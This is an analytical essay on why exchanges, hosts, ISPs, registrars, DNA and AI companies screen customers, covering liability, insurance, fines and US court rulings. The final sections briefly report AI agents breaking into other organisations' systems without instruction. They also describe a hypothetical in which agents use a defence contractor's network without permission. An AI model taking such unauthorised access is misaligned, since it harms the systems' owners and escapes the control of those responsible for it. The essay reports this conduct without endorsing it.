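The threat of prosecution still looked strong at the start of 2025. In January KuCoin's operator pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay nearly $300 million. In February OKX's operator pleaded guilty to the same offense and agreed to pay more than $500 million.

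The US government's priorities changed in 2025. In March President Trump pardoned BitMEX's founders and the company itself. In April the Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team, which had helped prosecute Binance. The department also told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges for their customers' crimes or for unwitting breaches of regulations. Trump pardoned Zhao in October.

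These changes especially weakened the threat of punishment for executives, since a manager who is caught can now hope for a pardon. Exchanges that check customers carelessly probably have less to fear too. But the new policy would not have protected a company that broke the rules as knowingly as Binance did.

In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to extend the rules by requiring more identity records for transfers across US borders, including cryptocurrency transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The existing duty to verify customers remains.

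Sanctions enforcement is still a serious threat. *Feds Reportedly Investigating Crypto Titan Binance Over Iran Sanctions* (McKay, 2026) reported that in September 2026 prosecutors were investigating whether Binance had broken US sanctions by failing to stop certain Iranian trades. Binance replied that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for violations. It was still under a court-ordered monitor, according to *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026).

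In October a senior Justice Department official confirmed that the department was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to its 2023 settlement. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) adds that prosecutors had applied to seize $61 million held at Binance, which they linked to black-market sales of Iranian oil. Prosecutors had not charged Binance or its staff, and the investigation could still end without charges. But if they prove a breach, they could revive the original charges and seek billions more in fines, according to *美 법무부, 바이낸스 43억 달러 합의 이행 조사* (채, 2026). Binance therefore has more to lose from poor checks than a competitor that has never had to settle.

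Binance's internal controls also remain in question. International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) reported in December that company records show Binance knew about some of an executive's suspicious transactions before it dismissed him and referred the matter to the Justice Department. The referral is an improvement on the years when Binance reported nothing to FinCEN, but the delay suggests that it could still be slow to act against someone valuable.

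The European Union relies more on licences. Under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied to exchanges since December 2024, a company needs authorisation from only one member state to serve customers in all of them. Countries could let existing companies continue without authorisation until July 2026 at the latest. Regulators can withdraw an exchange's authorisation without prosecutors having to win a criminal case, and losing legal access to the whole EU market could cost the exchange more than a fine.

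An exchange can still move to a country with weaker rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in June 2025 that only 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed were "largely compliant" with its standards for cryptocurrency, up from 32 a year earlier. Even a country that passes these rules may not enforce them, as Binance's first four years under US law showed.

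## Why do hosting and cloud companies act on abuse reports, or ignore them?

Hosting companies mostly decide for themselves how to handle customers who misuse their servers, whereas cryptocurrency exchanges have a legal duty to identify their customers. Court rulings on intermediaries set some limits, but following the industry's security advice is voluntary. Hosts vary considerably in what they do about abuse, according to *Security Reputation Metrics* (2023). A host usually learns of misuse only after the sale, when somebody complains to its abuse desk. The desk brings in no revenue and sometimes disconnects paying customers.

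Much of the best evidence comes from internet service providers (ISPs), which connect homes and offices to the internet, and domain registrars, which sell website names such as example.com. Both also run abuse desks.

### How an abuse desk works

An abuse report may be an email from a bank, an automated notice from a network that has received spam, or a message from a security specialist whom the staff know. *Economics of Malware* (van Eeten and Bauer, 2008) describes 41 interviews held in 2007 with people at ISPs, banks, software companies and other organisations. The ISPs said they gave the most weight to reports from trusted contacts. Many of the other reports were automated, such as the notice AOL sent to the network responsible whenever an AOL user marked an email as spam.

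Staff then triage the report by deciding whether it is true, how urgent it is and which customer it concerns. Outsiders see only a numerical internet address, and *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) points out that only the ISP can match it to a name.

The staff also have to work out whether the customer is a criminal or a victim. Some criminals register a domain name or rent a server for phishing, which means stealing passwords with a fake login page. Others break into an honest company's website and hide the fake page there. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, warn that disabling a hacked site's whole domain name harms its owner and visitors.

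The company then notifies the customer, who may need help removing the page or cleaning an infected computer. If the customer does nothing, or turns out to be the criminal, the company suspends the service. Some ISPs use a milder measure, a "walled garden" from which an infected computer can reach only security tools and software updates. The ISPs interviewed ended contracts only in a few extreme cases.

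Talking to customers is the expensive part of acting on abuse reports. One medium-sized ISP put the cost of an incoming call at €8 and an outgoing call at €16, and others said theirs were similar. If a web host makes €2 a month from a small customer, one outgoing call uses up eight months' profit. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) suggests that security is unlikely to be a high priority in shared hosting, where many websites share one server and margins are low. Clayton (2011) adds that ISPs gain little from handling reports and risk alienating customers if they threaten to disconnect them but refuse to give them free technical help.

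### What ignoring reports costs

In 2007 a committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that ISPs had no incentive to disconnect infected computers. Van Eeten and Bauer disagreed, because every ISP they interviewed was making substantial efforts that no regulation required. ISPs with good security were probably more willing to give interviews, so the interviews don't show how common such efforts were, but they do help explain why a company would make them.

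Blocklists gave ISPs a powerful reason to act on abuse reports. A blocklist is a list of internet addresses that send spam or host other abuse, and email companies use it to refuse messages. If the list includes an ISP's own mail servers, the ISP's honest customers can't get their email delivered. This happened to a medium-sized ISP after fraudsters opened more than a thousand email accounts with it and sent spam. Its customers made 30,000 calls to complain, which would have cost €240,000 at €8 per call.

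The ISP then changed how new customers opened email accounts and spent millions on equipment to monitor its network. It also blocked port 25, a channel that infected computers use to send spam. Blocking the port cost nothing, but security staff had spent years trying to get approval because the business managers feared upsetting customers. The managers agreed once the spam, which had always harmed people outside the ISP, also stopped their own customers' mail.

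A blocklist has this effect only if it hurts enough people. One security expert said that listing a single customer's address had "exactly zero impact on the ISP". Listing a whole range of addresses, or the ISP's own mail servers, usually got its attention. The most effective listings therefore work by cutting off honest customers. Blocklist operators also sometimes list addresses by mistake.

Other networks apply pressure more directly. Security staff at different ISPs know one another and trade favours, so an ISP that wants quick help from others during an attack has to respond to their complaints too. If it doesn't, the other ISPs may refuse its traffic. One interviewee said, "What enforces security on a service provider is threats from other service providers."

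This pressure can reach companies that care little about their reputation. One ISP sold connections to small hosts that kept their prices low by offering little support, and some of them were slow to answer complaints. Other networks complained to the ISP, and it made the hosts deal with the abuse because the abuse reflected badly on the ISP. DNA companies can't pressure one another this way because they don't depend on competitors to deliver their products.

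Security problems also increase ordinary support costs, since customers phone their ISP whenever something goes wrong. One medium-sized ISP estimated that it spent 1 to 2 per cent of its revenue on security-related support and abuse handling. Another tried to sell email virus filtering, but no more than 10 per cent of customers would pay for it. It then began filtering everyone's email at no extra charge because managers guessed that this would leave the company better off, though they "did not actually do the math".

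Card fraud gives companies another reason to check new accounts closely, since they may have to return the money when the card's owner notices. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that some phishers chose expensive domain names, including one priced at $69, because they were paying with stolen cards or cryptocurrency. Nearly half of the malicious names in their data cost $2 or less. None of these studies measured how much abuse card checks prevent.

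### Differences between companies, and rankings

Companies in the same business get very different results. Van Eeten et al. (2010) studied several years of data on computers that sent spam, a common sign of infection. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* reports that they found most of the infected computers belonged to customers of legitimate ISPs, and that infection rates varied widely between ISPs and between countries. This suggests that an ISP's own measures matter, though ISPs also differ in the customers they attract. Among hosting companies, some remove malicious content within hours, others respond slowly and selectively, and a few seem to ignore every notice.

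Publishing these differences might shame the worst companies into improving. Researchers and several authorities in the Netherlands identified the Dutch hosts with the worst records, and the authorities used the results to push the market towards better security. *Security Reputation Metrics*, which describes the project, does not measure whether the hosts improved, so it is weak evidence that rankings work.

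A ranking alone might not do much. Many of Van Eeten and Bauer's interviewees thought that home customers cared mainly about price, and most customers can't easily judge an ISP's security. A blocklist interrupts customers' service, so it doesn't depend on their judgement. The wrong company can also get a bad ranking if an abusive host spreads its customers across other companies' servers.

### Hosts that sell tolerance of abuse

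Some hosts make money from customers whom other hosts would disconnect. The security industry calls this "bulletproof hosting", a term that *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) applies to both open and tacit refusals to disconnect abusers. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, one of the larger bulletproof hosts, and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) used MaxiDed's database to reconstruct seven years of its business.

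MaxiDed had no network of its own. Fourteen outside merchants rented servers from a total of 394 legitimate hosts and offered them through MaxiDed's website, where they ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they would allow. MaxiDed handled the customers and payments and kept 20 per cent of each sale.

Hosting that allowed abuse was cheap. The median price of a virtual server was $35 a month if abuse was allowed and $25 if it was not, and for a whole physical machine the prices were $146 and $95. Supply also far exceeded demand, and customers bought only about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse. If one legitimate host had closed all its MaxiDed accounts, the merchants could have rented from hundreds of others.

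The legitimate hosts did act on some complaints, cutting off 15 to 23 per cent of the servers before the lease ended, depending on the type of abuse allowed. Customers adapted by taking shorter leases for riskier activities. Those who wanted to forge the source of their internet traffic, which helps in attacks that flood a target with data, typically paid for 31 days at a time, compared with 91 days for customers who bought servers with no permission for abuse.

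By a rough estimate, these suspensions cost a criminal little. Servers that allowed forged traffic had a median price of $174 a month. The hosts cut off 19 per cent of them early, and the typical customer then lost six days, worth about $35. The expected loss was therefore about $7, or 4 per cent of a month's rent. Many customers would barely notice this, though the estimate leaves out the trouble of moving to a new server.

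MaxiDed itself was more vulnerable. It took in $3.4 million over seven years and had about $280,000 left after paying for servers, before salaries and offices. A 9 per cent rise in server costs would have wiped this out. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small increase in operating costs might make such a business unsustainable.

That conclusion may be too hopeful, because MaxiDed's owners had another reason to keep it going. They also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that hosted child sexual abuse material. DepFile made about $4.4 million in profit but never paid MaxiDed the almost $400,000 it owed. The owners might have accepted losses at MaxiDed in return for cheap servers that were hard to trace to them. Other hosts that tolerate abuse may have different finances, and nobody has comparable records for them.

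Payment companies seem to have caused MaxiDed more trouble than most hosts did. MaxiDed found PayPal much harder to use during 2015 and gave it up completely in early 2018. But it was already taking a growing share of its revenue in bitcoin, and it added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. A payment company can therefore put pressure on a host only while the host's customers have no other convenient way to pay.

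### What attracts criminals to a registrar?

Phishers need a steady supply of new domain names because blocklists soon make the old ones useless. They buy most of these new names from a few registrars. Nosyk and colleagues identified about 28,000 names that criminals had registered for phishing, and 20 of the 157 registrars involved had sold 84 per cent of the names.

To find out why, the researchers collected data on 73 features of registrars and domain endings (such as .com or .top), including prices, free extras and identity checks. They had this information for 14,474 of the malicious names, which appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. They used one statistical model to relate a registrar's features to the number of malicious names it sold under each ending, and a second to compare the malicious names with about 15,400 harmless ones, chosen to reflect each registrar's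 share of the market.

| Feature | Number of malicious names | Odds that a name is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Price $1 lower | 6.6% higher | No clear difference |
| Discount $1 larger | 49% higher | 1.3% higher |
| Free web hosting | 88% higher | No clear difference |
| Customers can automate sign-up or purchases | 401% higher | No clear difference |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% lower | No clear difference |
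| Restrictions on who may register | 63% lower | 19% lower |
| Free security certificate | 81% lower | No clear difference |

The large numbers in the middle column come from the first model, which doesn't adjust for how many names a registrar sells in total. A big registrar that lets customers automate purchases will sell more names to everyone, including phishers, so the 401 per cent figure doesn't show that automation attracts criminals in particular. In the last row, registrars that offered free certificates sold fewer malicious names, even though phishers have good reason to want these certificates, which make a fake site look secure. Those registrars probably differed in other ways that the model didn't account for.

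Only discounts and restrictions (such as requiring an identity document, a local address or membership of a profession) were clearly related to abuse in both models. Their estimated effects are much smaller in the second model, but that model better shows what phishers want more than other customers do. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and funded the research, also cautions in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) that the percentages are correlations.

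A restriction that keeps criminals away from one registrar may send them elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research on China's .cn domain, which found that spammers switched to other domain endings after the operator raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and demanded more documents from buyers. The quality of the checks also matters. ICANN notes that .cn and Denmark's .dk both require identity checks, but .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused.

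It's unclear how many honest customers such checks drive away. ICANN says the checks did not appear to deter legitimate buyers, but the study itself suggests they might put off people who want a quick purchase. The data cover only registered domain names, so they can't show how many people gave up.

Most registrars did little checking before a sale. When the researchers tried to open accounts, 26 of the 31 registrars sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that a phone number worked. Two did not let them add names such as "facebook-login-page" to the shopping basket. Another registrar displayed an automatic description recommending a version of that name for an official Facebook login page.

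These habits make commercial sense. Discounts attract both honest customers and phishers, and the registrar earns money from both, while the people whose passwords are stolen are usually other companies' customers.

### Do reports and contract duties speed up removal?

Nosyk and colleagues also found that reporting phishing sites made little difference to how long they stayed online. They reported 768 malicious domain names to 22 registrars and compared them with names they had not reported. The reported names stayed online for an average of 70 minutes after they appeared on a blocklist, and the unreported names for 61.

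Abuse reports may still be useful. All the domain names in the test were already on blocklists, which many registrars may watch, and other people may have reported them too. The test also covered only names that somebody took offline within a month, so it left out cases in which the registrar never acted, where a report might have mattered most.

Faster removal didn't seem to discourage phishers from using a registrar either. In the first model, how long malicious names stayed online had almost no relationship to how many a registrar sold. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that even a short-lived site can collect enough passwords to be worth its price, and a phisher who buys a name for $2 needs very few victims to recover the money.

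In April 2024 ICANN changed its contracts to strengthen the duty to act on abuse. The old contracts required registrars to deal with complaints but did not clearly say how or how quickly. The new terms don't cover country endings such as .dk, whose operators have no such contract with ICANN. The domain names in the study date from before the change, so it can't show whether the stronger duty worked. Its results suggest the duty could protect people from phishing sites that slow registrars would otherwise leave online, but would do less to stop criminals from buying new names.

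### The US proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer when they sign up, keep records for two years and certify each year that their procedures were up to date. The companies would also have to ensure that foreign resellers checked their own customers. The proposal, which followed a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of American servers, also covered foreign customers who rent computing power to train large AI models.

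The department's analysis in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate counts a core group of cloud companies, and the high one includes industries that resell their services. The department said it lacked the data to value the benefits.

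The department expected each check to take 20 minutes. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), by i2Coalition, a trade association for hosts, registrars and cloud companies, puts the cost of that time at $39. It calls the estimate far too low and cites a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison is doubtful because a bank may have to investigate who owns a company and where its money comes from, which is a much bigger job than confirming the identity of someone who rents a server. The manual checks on DNA customers described earlier took about 16 minutes, close to the department's figure.

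i2Coalition's objection to the scope is stronger. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would in practice require identity checks on Americans too. The association also argued that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include blogging platforms, and that customers who valued their privacy would move to foreign companies. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's summary, notes that companies could face significant civil and criminal penalties. A company unsure whether the rule applied to it would therefore have had good reason to check everyone.

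The industry also doubted that the checks would work. i2Coalition quoted a US presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. The technology think tank ITIF supported the rule's aim but thought its measures would be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

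MaxiDed's records partly support these doubts. Most of its merchants seem to have rented servers as ordinary customers, without a formal reseller agreement. A legitimate host that checked identities would have learned the merchant's name but not the criminal's. The host could still have used that name to refuse the merchant a new account after repeated complaints. The rule would have made this easier for American hosts, but merchants could still have rented from hosts abroad.

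The proposal would have let companies apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran an approved programme to deter abuse, an alternative they might have preferred. i2Coalition wanted the department to develop such programmes with the industry before imposing any rule, and to give clear legal protection to companies that checked customers according to risk. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

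### Which abuse do companies stop unprompted?

ISPs dealt first with abuse that caused trouble for them. Spam and flood attacks led to blocklisting, complaints from other networks and calls from customers. Spyware, which quietly collects data from an infected computer, caused none of these and got much less attention. Its victims could lose more than spam recipients, but the ISP did not bear that loss.

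Even with spam, ISPs did only as much as they needed to. Several acted only after the problem passed a threshold. One large ISP contacted about 50 customers a day about infections and suspended those who did not fix them. At that rate, contacting 20,000 customers would take more than a year. A security officer at a large ISP estimated that quarantining every infected computer would affect tens of thousands of customers at any one time, and said the business side would never accept the support costs.

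ISPs also tended to wait for complaints, though most interviewees thought that outsiders reported only a small percentage of the infected computers on their networks. One called this "the two percent rule". Some European ISPs said that privacy law limited how closely they could monitor their customers, but some legal experts thought these ISPs had misunderstood the law. Van Eeten and Bauer's interviews date from 2007, so the numbers will have changed.

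Phishing is a partial exception, since registrars often remove malicious names within about an hour even though most of the victims are not their customers. Removal takes little effort because blocklists provide much of the evidence, and no legitimate customer will complain about losing a name used only for phishing. Registrars have been much slower to end the discounts and easy sign-ups that help phishers buy new names, because those changes could reduce legitimate sales.

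## Does legal liability lead providers to screen?

If courts made providers pay for the harm their customers cause, providers would have a reason to screen even for abuse that otherwise costs them nothing. In theory, a provider would then gain as much from screening as society does. The incentive is weaker in practice because a provider may be too small to pay, investigators may never trace the harm to it, and in the United States it has a good chance of winning the case.

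### Making the gatekeeper pay

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor were its main beneficiaries. He defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. It usually adds to the punishment of wrongdoers rather than replacing it. A DNA company is a good candidate for this liability, since courts can more easily make a company pay than deter someone planning mass murder.

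In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) model a platform that charges firms for access to its users and can spend money to find and block harmful firms. If harmful firms had to pay in full for the damage they did, they would stay away and nobody would need to sue the platform. If they can't pay, making the platform liable leads it to raise its price, which drives off harmful firms that gain little from access, and gives it a reason to look for the rest. A slightly higher price would not deter a terrorist ordering DNA, so for the most dangerous customers only the incentive to screen matters.

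In this model, the platform wants to block a harmful customer only if

> chance of harm × damages the platform would pay > price the customer pays

Suppose a customer pays a host €100 for a server and has a 1 in 10 chance of causing €5,000 of damage. If a court would make the host pay a tenth of the damage, the host's expected cost is €50, so it would rather keep this customer even if it could identify them for free. If the host had to pay half the damage, its expected cost would be €250 and it would gain €150 by blocking them.

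More liability isn't always better, though. Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability may be lower than the harm left uncompensated, because a platform bears little of the loss when it turns a customer away and might check too much if it had to pay for all the harm. They also find that a shopping site doesn't need to be liable if buyers bear all the harm themselves and can see how carefully the site checks its sellers. This exception rarely applies to the harms discussed here, since people who catch a disease or lose a password to a fake login page did not choose the provider.

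### Companies that can't pay

The gatekeeper may not be able to pay either. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Such people take too few precautions and take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to bear all the losses.

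Take an invented DNA company with €50 million in assets. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use its DNA to cause €10 billion of harm, and screening would remove 90 per cent of that risk. Society's gain from screening is

> €10 billion × 1/10,000 × 0.9 = €900,000 a year

Screening costs €200,000 a year, so it is well worth having. But the company can lose only its €50 million, so its own gain is

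> €50 million × 1/10,000 × 0.9 = €4,500 a year

If investigators can trace only one case in five to the company, its gain from screening falls to €900, less than 0.5% of the cost of screening.

If investigators traced every case, the company would need about €2.2 billion in assets before liability alone made screening worthwhile. If they traced one in five, liability alone would not make screening worthwhile at any level of assets, because even a company that could pay the full €10 billion would save only €180,000 a year by screening, less than the cost of screening.

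The legal standard also matters, but only a little. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell argues that negligence gives companies with few assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care removes their liability entirely instead of just making it less likely. If a court accepted screening as reasonable care, the small DNA company's gain in the example would rise from €4,500 to €5,000, but both amounts are far below the cost of screening. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, treat injurers who escape a lawsuit separately from those who can't pay, and conclude that negligence can be better or worse than strict liability.

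### What insurance, records and fines would change

A government could require the company to buy insurance, as most governments require of drivers. If the company had to insure against the full €10 billion and investigators traced every case, a fair premium would be €1 million a year without screening and €100,000 with it. Screening would save the company €900,000 a year in premiums, the same amount that society gains. But if investigators traced only one case in five, screening would cut the premium from €200,000 to €20,000. That saving of €180,000 is less than the cost of screening, so the company would still not screen.

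Insurance also works only if the insurer can tell who screens. Shavell shows that if it can't, compulsory cover can make companies less careful, because they pay the same premium whatever they do and no longer risk their own assets. An insurer can easily confirm that a DNA company has bought screening software. It would find it harder to judge how carefully staff read the flagged orders, though it could test them with fake orders. A small company may also find no insurer willing to cover it for €10 billion.

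Record-keeping helps investigators trace harm to its source. Members of the DNA consortium promise to keep records for eight years, but a company that cares only about profit has little reason to do so, since good records make it easier to sue. If better records raised the share of cases traced from one in five to four in five, the uninsured company's gain from screening would rise from €900 to €3,600, compared with a rise from €180,000 to €720,000 if it were fully insured. Better records therefore give a company little more reason to screen unless someone can pay the damages, although they still help the police.

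A regulator can fine a company for failing to screen without waiting for a disaster or tracing one to the company. Penalties for falsely promising to screen, such as those under the US False Claims Act, work the same way. Suppose inspectors visit the company once every four years on average and fine it €1 million if it isn't screening. The company can afford that fine, and its expected cost is €250,000 a year. But if inspectors came less than about once in 250 years, a fine large enough to deter the company would exceed its assets, and it would be judgment-proof again.

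The table shows how much the company gains each year from screening, before subtracting the €200,000 cost. The company screens only if the gain is more than €200,000.

| Arrangement | One case in five traced | Four cases in five traced |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | €900 | €3,600 |
| €500 million of insurance, cheaper for companies that screen | €9,900 | €39,600 |
| €10 billion of insurance, cheaper for companies that screen | €180,000 | €720,000 |
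| €10 billion of insurance at the same price for all | €0 | €0 |
| Liability plus inspections and a €1 million fine | €250,900 | €253,600 |

Shavell considers other remedies. A government could require companies to have a minimum amount of assets, but this would shut out some that could easily pay for the harm they cause on average. In the example, it would close any DNA company worth less than €2.2 billion. Prison can deter managers who have little money to lose, but it is expensive for society.

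### When looking is riskier than not looking

Many laws make a provider liable only for what it knew about. Hua and Spier note, for example, that platforms in the EU can avoid liability for users' illegal content if they are not aware of it. Such a rule spares providers from liability for things they couldn't have known about, but it also gives them a reason not to find out.

A host that monitors its servers can face more lawsuits than one that doesn't, even though it prevents most of the harm. Suppose a host has ten criminal customers. If it monitors them, it removes eight but reviews the other two and wrongly clears them, and the victims of those two can then show that the host had seen the evidence. If it never monitors, all ten stay, but nobody can prove it knew about any of them. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but usually only if the company already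 strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. A host that never set up monitoring may not meet that test.

AI companies could face a similar problem. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, asked lawyers whether the main US computer crime law covers AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems without being told to. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company intended the unauthorised access, and a former Justice Department official said he would not bring that charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer in private practice, thought only the first company could claim to be surprised. After several incidents, he said, "we can't say that anymore." If courts agree with him, a company that investigates and publishes its own incidents makes its next one harder to defend.

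A negligence rule can reduce this problem by treating a failure to screen as carelessness. The law can also protect companies that screen and report what they find.

### Too many reports and too few customers

High penalties for missed cases can make a provider report almost everyone. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that can be fined for failing to report money laundering but never for reporting an honest customer. The bank knows more about each transfer than it can explain in a short report, so the government has to choose what to investigate based mainly on which transfers the bank reports.

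An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. A bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its checks correctly classify 90 per cent of the criminal transfers and 90 per cent of the honest ones. They flag 1,080 transfers, 90 criminal and 990 honest, so one in 12 flagged transfers is criminal. Of the 8,920 unflagged transfers, one in 892 is criminal. Each report costs the bank €10. If the bank doesn't report a criminal transfer, there is a 1 per cent chance that the government will prosecute the case and fine the bank.

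Once the bank has done its checks, it will report a flagged transfer if the fine is above €12,000 and an unflagged one if the fine is above €892,000. With a fine of €500,000, it files 1,080 reports, and investigators find a criminal in one of every 12. If the fine rises to €1 million, it files 10,000 reports and investigators find a criminal in one of every 100, no better than if they chose transfers at random. In Takáts's model, very high fines lead to no more prosecutions than no fines at all, and they leave society worse off because the bank has paid for useless checks and reports.

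His American evidence fits the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year from then until 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Takáts relied on estimates that the amount of money laundering had stayed roughly constant, but estimates of a secret activity are necessarily rough. Other things changed after the attacks of September 2001, so the figures can't show that over-reporting caused the decline in prosecutions.

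Better evidence from Italy, however, shows that inspections led banks to file more suspicious transaction reports, and not only low-quality ones. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections, using other banks as a control group. Their result suggests that inspectors can ask for more reports without getting only useless ones, but it doesn't refute the model, which predicts harm only when the penalties are too high.

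Takáts proposed lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the example, a €10 fee would double the cost of reporting. The bank would then report unflagged transfers only if the fine were above €1.78 million, so a €1 million fine would no longer make it report them.

A provider can also protect itself by dropping a whole group of customers. Suppose a bank earns €50 a year from each of 1,000 small charities working in war zones, or €50,000 in total, and expects one of them to bring it a €100,000 penalty. A review that could find the bad customer would cost €60 per charity, more than the bank earns from each, so it closes all 1,000 accounts. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. The bank cited the risk of money laundering,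 but many of those who stood to lose the service were poor families who had done nothing wrong.

This is also why RAND Europe expects DNA companies to refuse more legitimate orders if screening becomes compulsory. A provider that had to pay for each wrongful refusal, or had to give reasons and hear an appeal, would have less reason to turn away unusual customers.

### What American courts have decided

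In the United States, it is hard to win a case against a provider that merely failed to stop customers from misusing its service. After an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism because the group had used their sites to recruit members and raise money. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not specifically helped with the attack. A provider that deliberately helped an attacker could still be liable.

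The Court went further in a copyright case in March 2026. Cox Communications, an ISP, had received more than 163,000 notices about customers who pirated music. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), Sony and other music companies argued that Cox kept repeat offenders for their subscription fees but disconnected customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

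The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions in which knowing about the infringement could be enough to make a provider liable. Justice Sotomayor argued in a separate opinion that courts should keep other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

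The ruling has mixed effects on screening. An internet provider can now read all the copyright notices it receives without much fear that what it learns will be used against it, but it can also ignore them at little legal risk. The decision interprets copyright law, so it doesn't settle what would happen to a DNA or AI company accused of negligence.

Safe harbours protect providers from liability, but only some require the provider to do anything in return. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites and hosts from most claims over what other people post, whether or not they screen it. The copyright safe harbour protects internet providers only if they meet conditions such as having a policy to disconnect repeat infringers in appropriate cases. A conditional safe harbour encourages screening only while providers fear being sued without its protection, and the Cox ruling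 has reduced that fear.

DNA companies may have less protection than websites because they make and ship a physical product. Courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for other companies' goods. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was not the seller of goods that outside vendors offered on its site, but California courts later held that it could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery and a defective hoverboard. The law firm Buchalter (2026) thinks these courts look mainly at the platform's practical role in getting the product to the customer. Dangerous DNA might not count as defective, though, because it may be exactly what the customer ordered. Victims might therefore have to prove that the company was negligent to sell it. There has been no known attack using synthetic DNA, so nobody has had such a case to bring.

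### Suits against AI companies

An AI company's legal position is less certain than a host's. Section 230 covers content that other people provide, so it may not protect a company whose own model generates the answers. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions that led him to kill her.

Families have also sued OpenAI over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account months earlier because of violent content. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold. The families argue that it should have warned the police. Their case is stronger because there is a record that OpenAI's own checks found the account, which would not exist if the company had never checked.

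American law doesn't usually require anyone to warn strangers about another person's violence or protect them from it. California's Supreme Court made an important exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), when it held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A court could extend this duty to AI companies, but a therapist knows each patient, while an AI company relies on software to pick out a few of its millions of users. If a company with 100 million users wrongly reported one in 10,000 of them, the police would receive 10,000 useless reports. Limiting the duty to specific and credible threats would avoid most of these reports, but some real attackers would go unreported.

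AI companies can often trace harm more easily than DNA companies because they can log each account's requests, but AI agents may make tracing harder. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI app to speed up a home internet connection. Agents from several companies work on the task together and end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which of them made the decision. The paper argues that the law should tie every AI action to an identifiable person, much as know-your-customer rules do for payments. Without such a law, liability could be as weak for some AI harms as it is for harms from synthetic DNA.

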